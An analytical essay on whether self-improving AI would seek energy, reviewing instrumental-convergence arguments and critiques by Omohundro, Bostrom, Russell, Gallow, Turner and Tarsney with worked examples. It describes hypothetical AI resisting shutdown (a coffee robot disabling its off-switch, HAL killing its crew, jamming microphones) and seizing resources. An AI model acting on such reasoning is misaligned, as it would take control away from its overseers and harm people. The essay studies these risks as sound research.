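# Would a Self-Improving AI Be Driven to Secure Its Own Power Supply?

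## The claim, the objection and the terms they use

A self-improving AI changes its own code, training or hardware in ways that improve its later performance, including its ability to make further changes. Like any computer, it would run on electricity, and some people conclude that it would eventually put its power supply ahead of everything else. They compare it to living things, which they say natural selection has shaped around the intake of food and sunlight. Others answer that the comparison fails because animals descend from creatures that managed to eat, while engineers build an AI and it need not behave like something that might starve.

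Some of the disagreement is about the words "drive", "goal" and "evolve", which the two camps do not always use in the same sense.

### The argument in steps

At full strength the argument has three premises and a conclusion. The wording here is a reconstruction, and no single author should have to answer for it:

1. Computation needs energy.
2. A self-improving system gains from more computation.
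3. Systems that take in more energy outlast and outgrow the rest.
4. So energy intake becomes the dominant drive of self-improving systems.

Nobody disputes that computation needs energy. A processor turns electricity into heat with every step it carries out. Strictly, it needs free energy, which is energy that can still do work, unlike the waste heat it gives off. Energy intake is the rate at which a system draws in usable energy, measured in watts. A laptop takes in a few tens of watts, and a large data centre takes in hundreds of millions. But a system that needs energy, such as a toaster, may do nothing to get it.

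The premise about gains from computation is mostly right. An AI that tests new designs can test more of them if it has more compute (processing capacity), which requires both chips and electricity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that better algorithms have historically depended on continued growth in compute. But it also reports that the compute needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, so a system can also improve by needing less power.

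The premise about outlasting and outgrowing shifts the subject from a single machine to a population of machines. Alfred Lotka made a similar proposal in biology in the 1920s, that selection favours organisms that capture more energy. For the premise to hold for AI, there must be many systems, they must differ in how much energy they obtain, and that difference must be why some last and spread. The last condition is easy to overlook, because high energy use and long life can go together without one causing the other. Suppose one chatbot is far more popular than another. Because it has more customers, it occupies more servers, draws more electricity and stays in service longer. Drawing twice the power would not help the unpopular chatbot, and its owner would probably shut it down sooner because of the bill.

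The conclusion then returns from the population to the behaviour of each system, using the word "drive". A drive is a tendency that a system acts on unless something in its design or situation counteracts it. The word implies no feeling. A robot vacuum cleaner that heads for its dock whenever the battery runs low has a drive to recharge. A drive is dominant if the system usually acts on it when it conflicts with the system's other aims, not only in an emergency. A diver whose tank is nearly empty will put air before everything else for a minute or two, but getting air is not her dominant drive, because it takes priority only in the emergency.

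The nearest argument by a named author is more modest. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) argued that AI systems with almost any goal would try to acquire four basic resources: "space, time, free energy and matter". He did not rank them or base his argument on natural selection. He said that competition between species, like competition in markets, removes only the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit, whereas a self-improving AI could inspect its own structure for every weakness it might ever have. The talk is therefore not a source for the view that energy would come first or that AI would repeat the history of life.

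His reasoning depends on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. If a woman buys a train ticket to visit her grandmother, the visit is her final goal and getting the ticket is an instrumental one. She no longer needs the ticket if a neighbour offers her a lift. Some instrumental goals serve many different final goals. A baker and a surgeon, for example, both do better with some sleep and some money. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that artificial agents with very different final goals would likewise share instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

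### The objection from origins

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when its members have different traits, pass them on, and leave different numbers of copies because of them. For example, a lawn mower cuts tall dandelions before they seed and misses short ones, so after enough summers the lawn has mostly short dandelions, without any plant having tried to be short. Fitness is the expected number of offspring or copies that a variant leaves. It has little to do with strength, and it depends on the surroundings. Short dandelions that do well under the mower may do badly in a meadow, where the grass shades them.

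The objectors say that hunger and the fear of death evolved over a very long time because animals without them were less likely to leave descendants. Engineers, by contrast, choose what an AI is for, train it, and keep the versions that do the job. The AI never has to feed itself in order to have successors, so the objectors think that expecting it to guard its power supply wrongly assumes it shares an animal's history. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has argued a version of this for years.

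The objection removes one reason for expecting an energy drive but doesn't rule out others. Birds evolved flight and engineers designed aeroplanes to fly, so a trait that selection produced in animals can arise in machines another way. The example also partly supports the objection, because aeroplanes fly only because people wanted them to and worked hard at it. The remaining question is whether an energy drive would also appear only if engineers worked to create it, or could arise unintentionally along with abilities they did want.

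### What is in dispute, and how a drive could arise

People often confuse three questions: whether a self-improving AI would have an energy drive, whether that drive would dominate its other aims, and whether evolution is a good reason to expect it. A robot vacuum cleaner has an energy drive, but the drive doesn't dominate, since the machine goes back to cleaning once it has charged. The drive came from an engineer who wrote the docking routine, not from evolution. The example therefore lends almost no support to the strong claim. Omohundro's argument from goals may hold even if every comparison with biology fails.

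A machine could come to have such a drive in four ways. The first is reasoning from a goal, in which a system that makes plans works out that it cannot finish its task without electricity and might do the task better with more. The second is selection, in which variants whose behaviour happens to bring in more energy leave more copies, whether or not any of them has a plan. The third is design, in which engineers build the tendency in because it is useful, as they did with the vacuum cleaner. The fourth is imitation of human text, in which a language model reproduces the concern for survival that is common in what people have written, including stories about machines that refuse to let anyone switch them off.

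Each route requires different evidence. If the drive comes from reasoning, it should weaken when the task is small or when more power would not help. If it comes from selection, there must be a population in which power intake affects the number of copies. If it is designed, it will appear in the specification. If it is imitated, it may appear or disappear depending on how a prompt is worded, which would make it unlikely to be dominant, though it could still be harmful. The objection from origins applies directly only to selection.

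### Self-modification and selection

"Self-evolving" is now a common label for AI that alters itself, and it covers two quite different processes. In goal-directed self-modification, a system examines itself, makes a change to do better at something, and keeps the change if it helps, as a cook does when tasting soup and adding salt. In blind variation followed by selection, which is how dandelions evolved, changes arise whether or not they are useful, and the less successful variants leave fewer copies.

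The survey in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) counts both deliberate changes and selection as self-improvement. It includes Self-Refine, in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers, and GENOME, which applies evolutionary operators to a model's parameters. It also includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which combines the two approaches by rewriting its own program code and managing an archive of agents. Zhang and colleagues observe that even the most sophisticated of these systems depend on external benchmarks and on criteria that people devised. They class nearly all present systems as weak self-improvers, which get better at tasks within a fixed framework and run into diminishing returns. They find no deployed system that has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

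A November 2026 preprint describes an unusually pure case of the goal-directed kind. Researchers at the University of Illinois and five other US universities gave a model graded answers to practice math problems and access to its own weights, the 27 billion numbers that store what it has learned. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight reported sessions under one version of the procedure, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

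Nothing in that set-up favoured an edit for drawing more power. The measure of success was accuracy in mathematics, so a tendency to seek electricity could have emerged only if it improved that accuracy. For systems that do use selection, it also matters what the test is and who set it. A program can go through a thousand generations of mutation and sorting and still have no drive to seek energy, if energy never affected which variants the experimenters kept.

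### Self-improvement in late 2026

Whether AI already improves itself depends a good deal on what a writer means by "recursive self-improvement". In a note on the economists' paper, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, lists writers who apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models, and others who reserve it for feedback strong enough to bring faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a company report of November 2026, uses the wide sense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published late that month, ties the term to full automation, with no need for human intervention. AI is already improving itself in the wide sense, but the companies' own figures show that it is not doing so in the narrow sense.

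Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the term comes from a scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and it means that a system can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and it did not work fully autonomously in any area measured. Anthropic drew the figures from internal records, including Slack messages.

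OpenAI reports that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, with 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the software that serves models to users. Some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The same article says that researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant.

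METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Outsiders can only partly check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Still, a company that doubles its pace of improvement without faster growth in compute is not an obvious example of progress through ever greater energy use.

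Could the process keep itself going? Cunningham and colleagues answer with a model in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Suppose that a 1% rise in the efficiency of algorithms changes the rate of new improvements by *a*% directly. Suppose also that it raises AI capabilities by *b*%, and that each 1% of added capability speeds up new improvements by *c*%. Progress then accelerates under its own power if

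*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Below 1, each advance makes the next one proportionally slower, and growth tails off. By what the economists call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the condition to hold, and the gain since coding agents appeared has been about 9%. So the loop was not self-sustaining when they wrote in September, though they think it is getting stronger and do not rule out that it will become self-sustaining soon.

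This condition assumes that human labour and compute stay constant. If the sum passed 1, AI would keep improving faster and faster on the same chips and roughly the same electricity, so self-improvement would not necessarily require a growing supply of energy. This may not happen, because research experiments need compute and a shortage of it would push *c* down. A fuller version of the model therefore adds a feedback loop in which capable AI earns revenue that pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues list power among the possible limits on compute growth.

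In that loop, the firm buys the electricity. The operators of today's AI systems sign the contracts with utilities, build or rent the data centres, and decide how much compute each project gets. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents came to $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, and people chose to use that much. AI's energy use can therefore rise steeply without any AI system tending to seek energy. Anyone who cites the rise as evidence of such a tendency has to explain why human purchasing decisions would not produce the same rise.

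## Why almost any goal could lead a machine to want energy

### From a game of chess to a power supply

Omohundro built his 2008 talk around a robot whose goal is to win at chess, which sounds harmless. He called a system intelligent if it has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. The goal could be anything, and the system could be a neural network or a theorem prover.

The robot needs a way to choose between moves whose results are uncertain. The usual method is to calculate each move's expected utility by giving each possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplying that number by the outcome's probability, and adding up the results. If a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, an opening that wins six games in ten has an expected utility of 0.6, which beats an opening that wins five in ten. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would all come to choose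 this way, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving from each city to the one they prefer, using fuel without ever settling on one. A robot that found such a loop in its own code would have a reason to rewrite it.

According to the argument, a robot that is switched off wins no more games, so plans that lead to a shutdown score badly and the robot has a reason to avoid them. It also has a reason to acquire the four basic resources, because they help with nearly any goal. With more electricity, it could search further ahead or play a thousand games at once. Since its goal is only about chess, it gives no weight to whoever was using the electricity before. Saying that such a machine "wants" energy means that its goal gives it a reason to get some.

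How much energy is useful to a machine depends heavily on how its goal is worded. Omohundro's robot values every future game, so another kilowatt-hour is always useful to it. If its goal were only to win this afternoon's game, it would need electricity only until that game ended.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument into a general thesis about intelligent agents. An agent whose goal partly concerns the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. With advanced enough technology, free energy can also serve almost any goal, since a machine could use it to think faster or run backup systems. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use energy from outside to work out better arrangements for that region and to protect it.

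Bostrom's argument doesn't rely on a premise about evolution either, and he accepts much of the objection from origins. He would expect an intelligent alien to care about food, air and the energy it spends, because it evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake. He claims that a machine that doesn't value its own survival would still have a reason to survive if, say, its goal were to count the grains of sand on a beach. A critic of this claim has to deny either that the machine pursues its goal by planning or that energy is worth what the machine must give up to get it.

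The word "drive" makes this harder to see. Omohundro used it in the title of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, but Bostrom thinks it wrongly suggests an inner urge, like hunger. He observes that most people have good reason to file a tax return, yet nobody calls that a drive. A machine that reasons from a goal would treat its power supply the same way, securing it because other things depend on it and stopping when they no longer do.

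Bostrom also attaches conditions. An agent without easy ways to gather resources, or to turn them into something useful, may do better not to gather them. One that arrives after its rivals may find everything within reach already taken. Software that can copy itself need not protect any particular machine, so it might let one data centre lose power as long as a copy with the same goal is running in another.

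### What a backup supply is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the price. Suppose a task is worth *V* = 1 if a machine completes it and nothing otherwise. The power fails before completion with probability *p*, and a backup battery that removes this risk costs *c*, in the same units. Without the battery, the task is worth (1 − *p*)*V* on average. With it, the machine gets *V* − *c*. The battery is therefore a good buy only if

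*pV* > *c*.

Suppose a backup battery lowers a machine's result by 0.02 but protects it from an outage that would reduce the result to zero. If the grid is poor and the chance of such an outage is *p* = 0.1, the battery raises the expected result from 0.90 to 0.98. If the grid is good and *p* = 0.001, the battery lowers the expected result from 0.999 to 0.98, so buying it would serve the machine's goal badly.

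A longer task can make the battery worth buying. Suppose the risk is still 0.001 per period, but the task lasts 1,000 periods and fails completely if the power goes off in any of them. The chance of at least one power cut is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, so the battery is now worth about thirty times its price. It becomes worth its price once the task lasts 21 periods. A machine with a distant goal could therefore have a strong reason to secure its power supply even where power cuts are rare.

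That result assumes that the machine pays for the battery only once. If it paid 0.02 every period, the total would be 20, or twenty times the value of the task. The result also assumes that a power cut ruins all the work so far. If the machine saves its work at the end of each period and the power returns, it can expect to lose about one period's work in a thousand, and the battery is again not worth buying.

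| Situation | Expected loss without a battery | Price of the battery | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period, poor grid | 0.1 | 0.02 | Yes |
| One period, good grid | 0.001 | 0.02 | No |
| 1,000 periods, a power cut ruins everything | 0.63 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 1,000 periods, the machine saves its work | about 0.001 | 0.02 | No |

The same reasoning applies to drawing more power as well as to keeping the supply on. If doubling its electricity would raise a machine's chance of success from 95% to 97%, the extra electricity is worth only those two percentage points. Doubling it again might add half a percentage point. A machine with a single task soon reaches a point where more power isn't worth having.

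Bostrom warns against relying on that. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could still use energy to check the count again and again, because some doubt always remains. It would keep checking forever if checks carried no penalty and it had nothing better to do, but a small penalty is enough to stop it. Say the machine starts with a 1% doubt, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt but carries a penalty of 0.0001. The first check gains 0.009 and the second 0.0009. A third would gain 0.00009, less than the penalty, so the machine stops after two.

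A deadline has a similar effect. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes an AI whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. The machine needs enough charge to get to the shop and back, but a detour to gather more energy or other resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

Gallow's larger complaint is that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what it would pursue. Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. In the battery example's terms, the usual argument shows that *pV* is greater than zero but doesn't subtract *c*. Bostrom's answer would be that technology lowers *c*. Once someone knows how to build a self-copying space probe, launching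 just one could be enough to gather the resources of a large part of the observable universe. Gallow replies that a cost is whatever an agent would rather avoid, so anyone who assumes that costs are low for a superintelligent machine is already making assumptions about its desires. A machine that wanted only to calculate digits of pi might count any time spent on something else as a cost.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He also asks how far agents would go in pursuing such a goal. Nearly everyone tries to get some money, but few people rob banks for it, and hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity. With energy, the range would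 run from a robot that returns to its dock, to one that taps the neighbour's supply, to one that takes over the grid, and showing that a machine would do the first does very little to show that it would do the last.

### Coffee, off switches and safeguards

In a 2019 *Scientific American* opinion piece, "Don't Fear the Terminator", Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people exaggerate the risk of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, disputed this in a Facebook thread reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

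Russell's example was a robot that fetches coffee. He described its task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent's actions move it between states and earn rewards. The only reward is for the coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The best solution includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that he had given the robot no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

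He was right about his model, and the battery formula shows why the probability can be so small. The robot gives up nothing by pressing the button, so *c* is zero, and *pV* exceeds zero whenever there is any risk. The disagreement is about whether anyone would build a machine for which *c* is zero.

LeCun thought that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a machine without safeguards in its objective, which he compared to a car without brakes. Designers would include terms that penalize harming people, and would keep a way to add new ones when something went wrong. Zador said that attacking people is risky for a robot that isn't all-powerful, since they would retaliate. He also thought it an unnatural way to reach a goal, like answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4. All these points raise *c*, and they apply just as well to electricity. A robot that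 took electricity from another building would risk having its owner unplug it.

Russell answered that people put the wrong objective into powerful systems all the time. He saw an example in LeCun's remark that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, since the company had given that objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought the change showed that people notice bad effects and correct them. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that they might partly disagree about how much safety is enough: LeCun and Zador would perhaps accept a 99.9% chance of getting the objective right, and Russell would not. Bengio also worried that people would have less time to correct mistakes as systems became more powerful.

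LeCun's other main point was that the robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, after which anyone can turn it off. This fits the calculation for short tasks, and many people who worry about coffee robots give it too little attention. It works less well for jobs with no end, such as keeping a café's customers supplied with coffee. In 2019 LeCun could also say that almost no AI system was autonomous, but OpenAI's agents now complete many research tasks of two to four hours by themselves.

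Training could also lead an agent to value energy for its own sake. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to value the keys as well, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Similarly, an agent trained where a fuller battery always meant a better score might come to treat energy as a final goal and keep charging even after finishing its task. Thorstad thinks such mistakes are less likely in systems trained on very broad data, and notes that many of the known examples come from very simple agents.

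Thorstad makes a similar reply to a famous worry of Russell's, that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible might give everyone alive tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, it refused, explaining that the aim was to save lives. Its answer took account of a limit that the instruction had left out. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine would take every order literally, but an answer to a question is weak evidence of what a system would do with access to the power supply and a long task to finish.

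LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, which may be true of animals. But for an agent that maximises expected utility, an instrumental goal is worth whatever the agent would lose by neglecting it. If a power cut would certainly ruin the task, the machine has as much reason to prevent the power cut as to do the task. To weaken the goal of staying on, a designer has to give the machine another goal or let it succeed without staying on.

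The second option is to attach a condition to the goal. In a 2026 essay, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that goals can be conditional, using the example of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL kills all but one of its crew after learning that they mean to disconnect it. That behaviour might follow from the goal "complete the mission", but less easily from "complete the mission unless the crew call it off", because a machine with the second goal can shut down on request without failing.

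But the machine may then have a reason to interfere with the condition. Suppose HAL values a finished mission at 1 and an obedient shutdown at 0. It will do better if the crew never give the order, so it might jam their microphones. If it values the shutdown more than the mission, it will do better by provoking them to give the order. HAL has no reason to influence the order only if it values both outcomes equally, so designers would have to make the two values equal, and a self-improving system would have to keep them equal every time it changed its own code.

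Even a perfect condition covers only what the crew decide. If a fuse blows halfway to Jupiter without any order from the crew to stop, *pV* > *c* still applies, so HAL would keep looking after its batteries. The condition would have removed the part of HAL's job that led to the crew's deaths, and the crew would still want it to maintain the batteries.

### Taking energy from places the machine doesn't care about

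A machine might also leave people alone because it has no interest in them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) tests that idea with a mathematical model of a universe divided into regions. At each step, an agent acts in every region with the resources it has allocated there, and its actions may consume or produce resources. The agent cares about the final state of some regions and is indifferent to others. It always chooses the best complete plan.

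Their key notion is a "cheap lunch", a plan that uses some resources without permanently losing any and produces extra ones along the way. One example they give is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. They prove three results about cheap lunches in a region the agent is indifferent to.

- If a cheap lunch fits alongside an optimal plan for the other regions, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the indifferent region.
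- If those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve, then every optimal plan takes resources from it.
- The same holds if the agent cares a little about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than anything at stake there.

To illustrate the last result, suppose an agent could lose at most 5 units of value by covering a meadow with solar panels. If the electricity adds 8 units to the value of its other projects, every optimal plan includes the panels. If it adds only 3, the theorem no longer guarantees this.

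Benson-Tilsen and Soares then made energy explicit in a toy version called the Bit Universe. Every region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and leaves permanent disorder in its place, or spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many ones as possible, but only in some regions. If it has four zeros in a region it cares about and four bits in a region it doesn't, it burns the second set and uses the energy to flip the first. If it cares about both regions, it still changes both, turning whatever it can into ones and using what remains as fuel.

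Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI would have reason to take Earth's energy even if it could find plenty elsewhere in space, unless taking it used more than it yielded. They are replying to critics who suggested that, with so much energy in space, such an AI would have no need to compete with humans for it. They note that a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day (about 2.8 kilowatt-hours), and that the plants and other living matter on an average square metre hold about ten times that much chemical energy.

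The result depends on several assumptions that help the agent. The agent effectively knows everything it needs to, and it stands outside its environment, so the model handles the agent's own survival awkwardly. Only the final state counts, so the agent is never in a hurry, unlike the milk robot. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge the first two limits and say that their model may have little bearing on which plans a real, limited program would find. They also expect an agent to trade whenever trade gains it more than force would, so a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity might simply buy its electricity.

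The second theorem also requires that extra energy make a better result possible. If a machine can already achieve its goal fully with the power it has, only the first theorem applies. Some optimal plans then take the energy and others leave it, and the slightest drawback to taking it makes leaving it the better choice. Bounded goals are therefore useful to designers, but a goal has to be bounded in every respect that counts towards achieving it, including how certain the machine must be that it has finished.

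### If nobody knows the goal

The reasoning so far assumes that we know the machine's goal. Bostrom's thesis is meant to hold even when we don't, because energy and other resources are supposed to help with most goals. Several researchers have tried to define "most" precisely.

The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so having money increases a person's power and being handcuffed reduces it. They say an agent "tends to" take an action if that action is optimal for most reward functions, meaning most ways of assigning rewards to the states the agent could reach. They attribute the tendency to seek power to symmetries in the layout of the agent's options.

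A small example shows how a symmetry can do this. A robot with a nearly empty battery can either run one nearby errand or charge first and then choose one of nine errands farther away. If the nearby errand has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of any of the nine distant errands makes charging the better choice. So if neither charging nor the delay reduces the reward, charging is the best first step for nine tenths of the possible rankings.

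Turner and colleagues proved results about optimal policies, meaning perfect solutions to a problem, and left it to later work to extend them to the policies that real systems learn. "Most reward functions" also refers to the whole mathematical set of reward functions, and a developer who trains a delivery robot picks from a narrow and unusual part of that set. The nine-to-one ratio depends on which errands the modeller listed.

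Gallow set up the problem differently and found much weaker tendencies. He imagined a superintelligent agent whose desires about how the world turns out are chosen at random. How much it likes each possible world is drawn independently, with the same expected value for every world and probabilities symmetrical around that value. In a one-off decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two courses of action. Gallow found no general bias towards gaining resources or staying alive.

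Gallow did find some other biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions whose consequences are easier to predict. In many decisions it is also more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, and it leans towards choices that leave it more options later. Two of these biases might favor backup power, since it makes the future less dependent on the grid and keeps options open. But all three only make some choices more likely than others, and the favored choice can still be unlikely. He writes that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't at all likely to say either.

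One reply is that an agent can be equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans and still be more likely to take one first step than another. In the example of the robot's ten errands, the robot is as likely to prefer "run the nearby errand" as "charge, then go to the library", and the same holds for every other pair of plans, as Gallow's theorem requires. But nine of the ten plans begin at the charger, so the robot will probably charge first. Instrumental convergence is a claim about early moves that improve an agent's later position, and comparing whole plans can obscure such moves.

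Gallow's own result about keeping choices open partly answers this objection, but he denies that it is a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option. An agent that has random desires and settles on a complete plan at the start will therefore probably choose roulette.

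This strange prediction comes from the way Gallow draws the agent's desires at random. He gives each possible world its own separate value, so the agent may love a world in which it survives three rounds and hate one in which it survives four, or prefer 1,000 paperclips to both 999 and 1,001. Someone with an ordinary desire for paperclips generally values similar worlds similarly, and energy is useful to them because it raises the number of paperclips in many worlds. Gallow chose the random draw because Bostrom holds that intelligence places almost no limit on what an agent might want. If developers can influence what their systems want, the random draw is a poor guide for either side. Gallow calls for empirical work on the desires that AI systems are likely to have.

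In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for results that hold for a wide range of random draws of an agent's goals. He too assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and he measures its power by the range of probabilities it can bring about. Suppose a robot can aim for a library, a school or a clinic. On a weak battery, it reaches the place it aims for 60% of the time and ends up at each of the others 20% of the time. On a full battery, the figures are 80% and 10%. As long as the robot prefers some of these places to others, it does better with the full battery. Tarsney proves that when one option expands an agent's possibilities in every direction like this, an agent with randomly drawn goals is practically certain to choose it. He names energy, money and computing power as resources that might have this effect.

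Such an agent would also take risks to get more power. If the robot values only the clinic, its expected value is 0.6 with the weak battery and 0.8 with the full one. To get the full battery, it should therefore accept up to a 25% chance of ending up with nothing.

But a single goal that energy doesn't help is enough to weaken the theorem. If the robot can also stay in the garage, which it can do with certainty on either battery, then a robot that likes the garage best gains nothing from the extra charge. The theorem then shows only that a robot with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the full battery, with no guarantee of how much more likely. Tarsney warns that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that any resource helps with every possible end, and that real choices nearly always rule something out.

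Tarsney also shows that many options can't be ranked by power unless one knows what the agent wants. A machine might be able to afford a generator or a better camera, but not both. The generator would let it work through a blackout and the camera would let it see in the dark, so each offers something the other doesn't. Knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict which it will buy. Tarsney expects such predictions to work better for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, and a machine in that position could have both.

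## Whether energy would rank above chips, money and efficiency

A machine that can afford a generator or a camera, but not both, needs a way to compare them. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, suggested one by asking how much space the heart and lungs should each get in a human body. A bigger heart pumps more blood and bigger lungs take in more air, but they compete for space. If a little more space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the designer should take it from the lungs, and keep adjusting until a little more space would do equal good in either.

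He called this the resource balance principle and expected self-improving systems to apply it throughout their design, for example when dividing hardware between memory and processors. Omohundro wrote in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that every part should have the same marginal contribution to expected utility, meaning the gain from giving that part slightly more of a resource. A person without lungs dies within minutes, but under this principle an extra cubic centimetre of space in the body should go to the lungs only if it would be more useful there than elsewhere. Similarly, a machine that cannot run without electricity need not prioritise more electricity over more memory.

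When a machine can buy what it needs, the principle becomes a rule about the last dollar:

(gain from one more unit of power) / (price of power) = (gain from one more chip) / (price of a chip).

If $1,000 of electricity would raise the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points and $1,000 of chips would raise it by 0.4, the machine should buy chips. Each further purchase of chips usually adds less than the one before, so the gain from chips falls toward the gain from electricity, and once the two are equal, neither resource ranks first.

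Some inputs are not for sale when a machine needs them. Economists can still value them by their shadow price, which is the gain from one more unit of a scarce input, whatever its market price. A camper with ten matches and no dry wood gains nothing from an eleventh match but a great deal from an armful of wood. By this measure, energy would dominate a machine's behaviour if more energy nearly always brought a greater gain, relative to the effort of getting it, than more of anything else.

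### Chips without power, and power without chips

Chips and electricity are like wood and matches, since neither computes anything alone. The simplest model has them work in fixed proportions:

output = min(chips/*a*, power/*b*).

Here *a* is the number of chips and *b* the amount of power needed to produce one unit of output, and "min" means the smaller of the two figures. *The Great GPU Shortage*, an article by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, equates a 50-megawatt cluster with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or roughly 2.1 kilowatts per chip. If one unit of output is the work of one chip at full speed, then *a* is 1 and *b* is about 2.1 kilowatts.

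Suppose a machine controls 24,000 of these chips.

| Power available | Chips running | Gain from 1 more megawatt | Gain from 480 more chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | 19,200 | 480 chips' work | none |
| 50 MW | 24,000 | none | none |
| 60 MW | 24,000 | none | 480 chips' work |

With 40 megawatts, the machine has reason to seek more electricity, but not more chips. At exactly 50 megawatts, it gains nothing from more of either alone and has to get both. Once more chips arrive, it has reason to seek electricity again.

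The model is too rigid in assuming that a small shortage of electricity leaves the affected chips completely idle, since operators can run chips more slowly to save power. It also leaves out memory, cooling and network cables, which would compete with energy for priority. A machine with an open-ended goal would still increase its energy intake for as long as it could, but in step with its other inputs.

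### What an hour of computing costs

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip still in wide use, rented for $2.35 an hour on one-year contracts in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. If running it takes 1 kilowatt and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs 8 cents an hour, or about 3% of the rent.

One kilowatt is somewhat too low. Nvidia rates the chip at 0.7 kilowatts, but the research institute Epoch AI estimates in *AI energy use* that such chips account for only about 40% of the power an AI data centre uses. Including its share of the remaining power, each chip needs 1.75 kilowatts, which costs 14 cents an hour, or 6% of the rent. Rents range from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour in IntuitionLabs's survey, *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), so electricity costs between 2% and 9% of the rent.

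Between October 2025 and March 2026, the contract rent rose by 65 cents an hour, more than four times the hourly cost of electricity. A machine paying its own costs would have saved far more from a steady rent than from free electricity.

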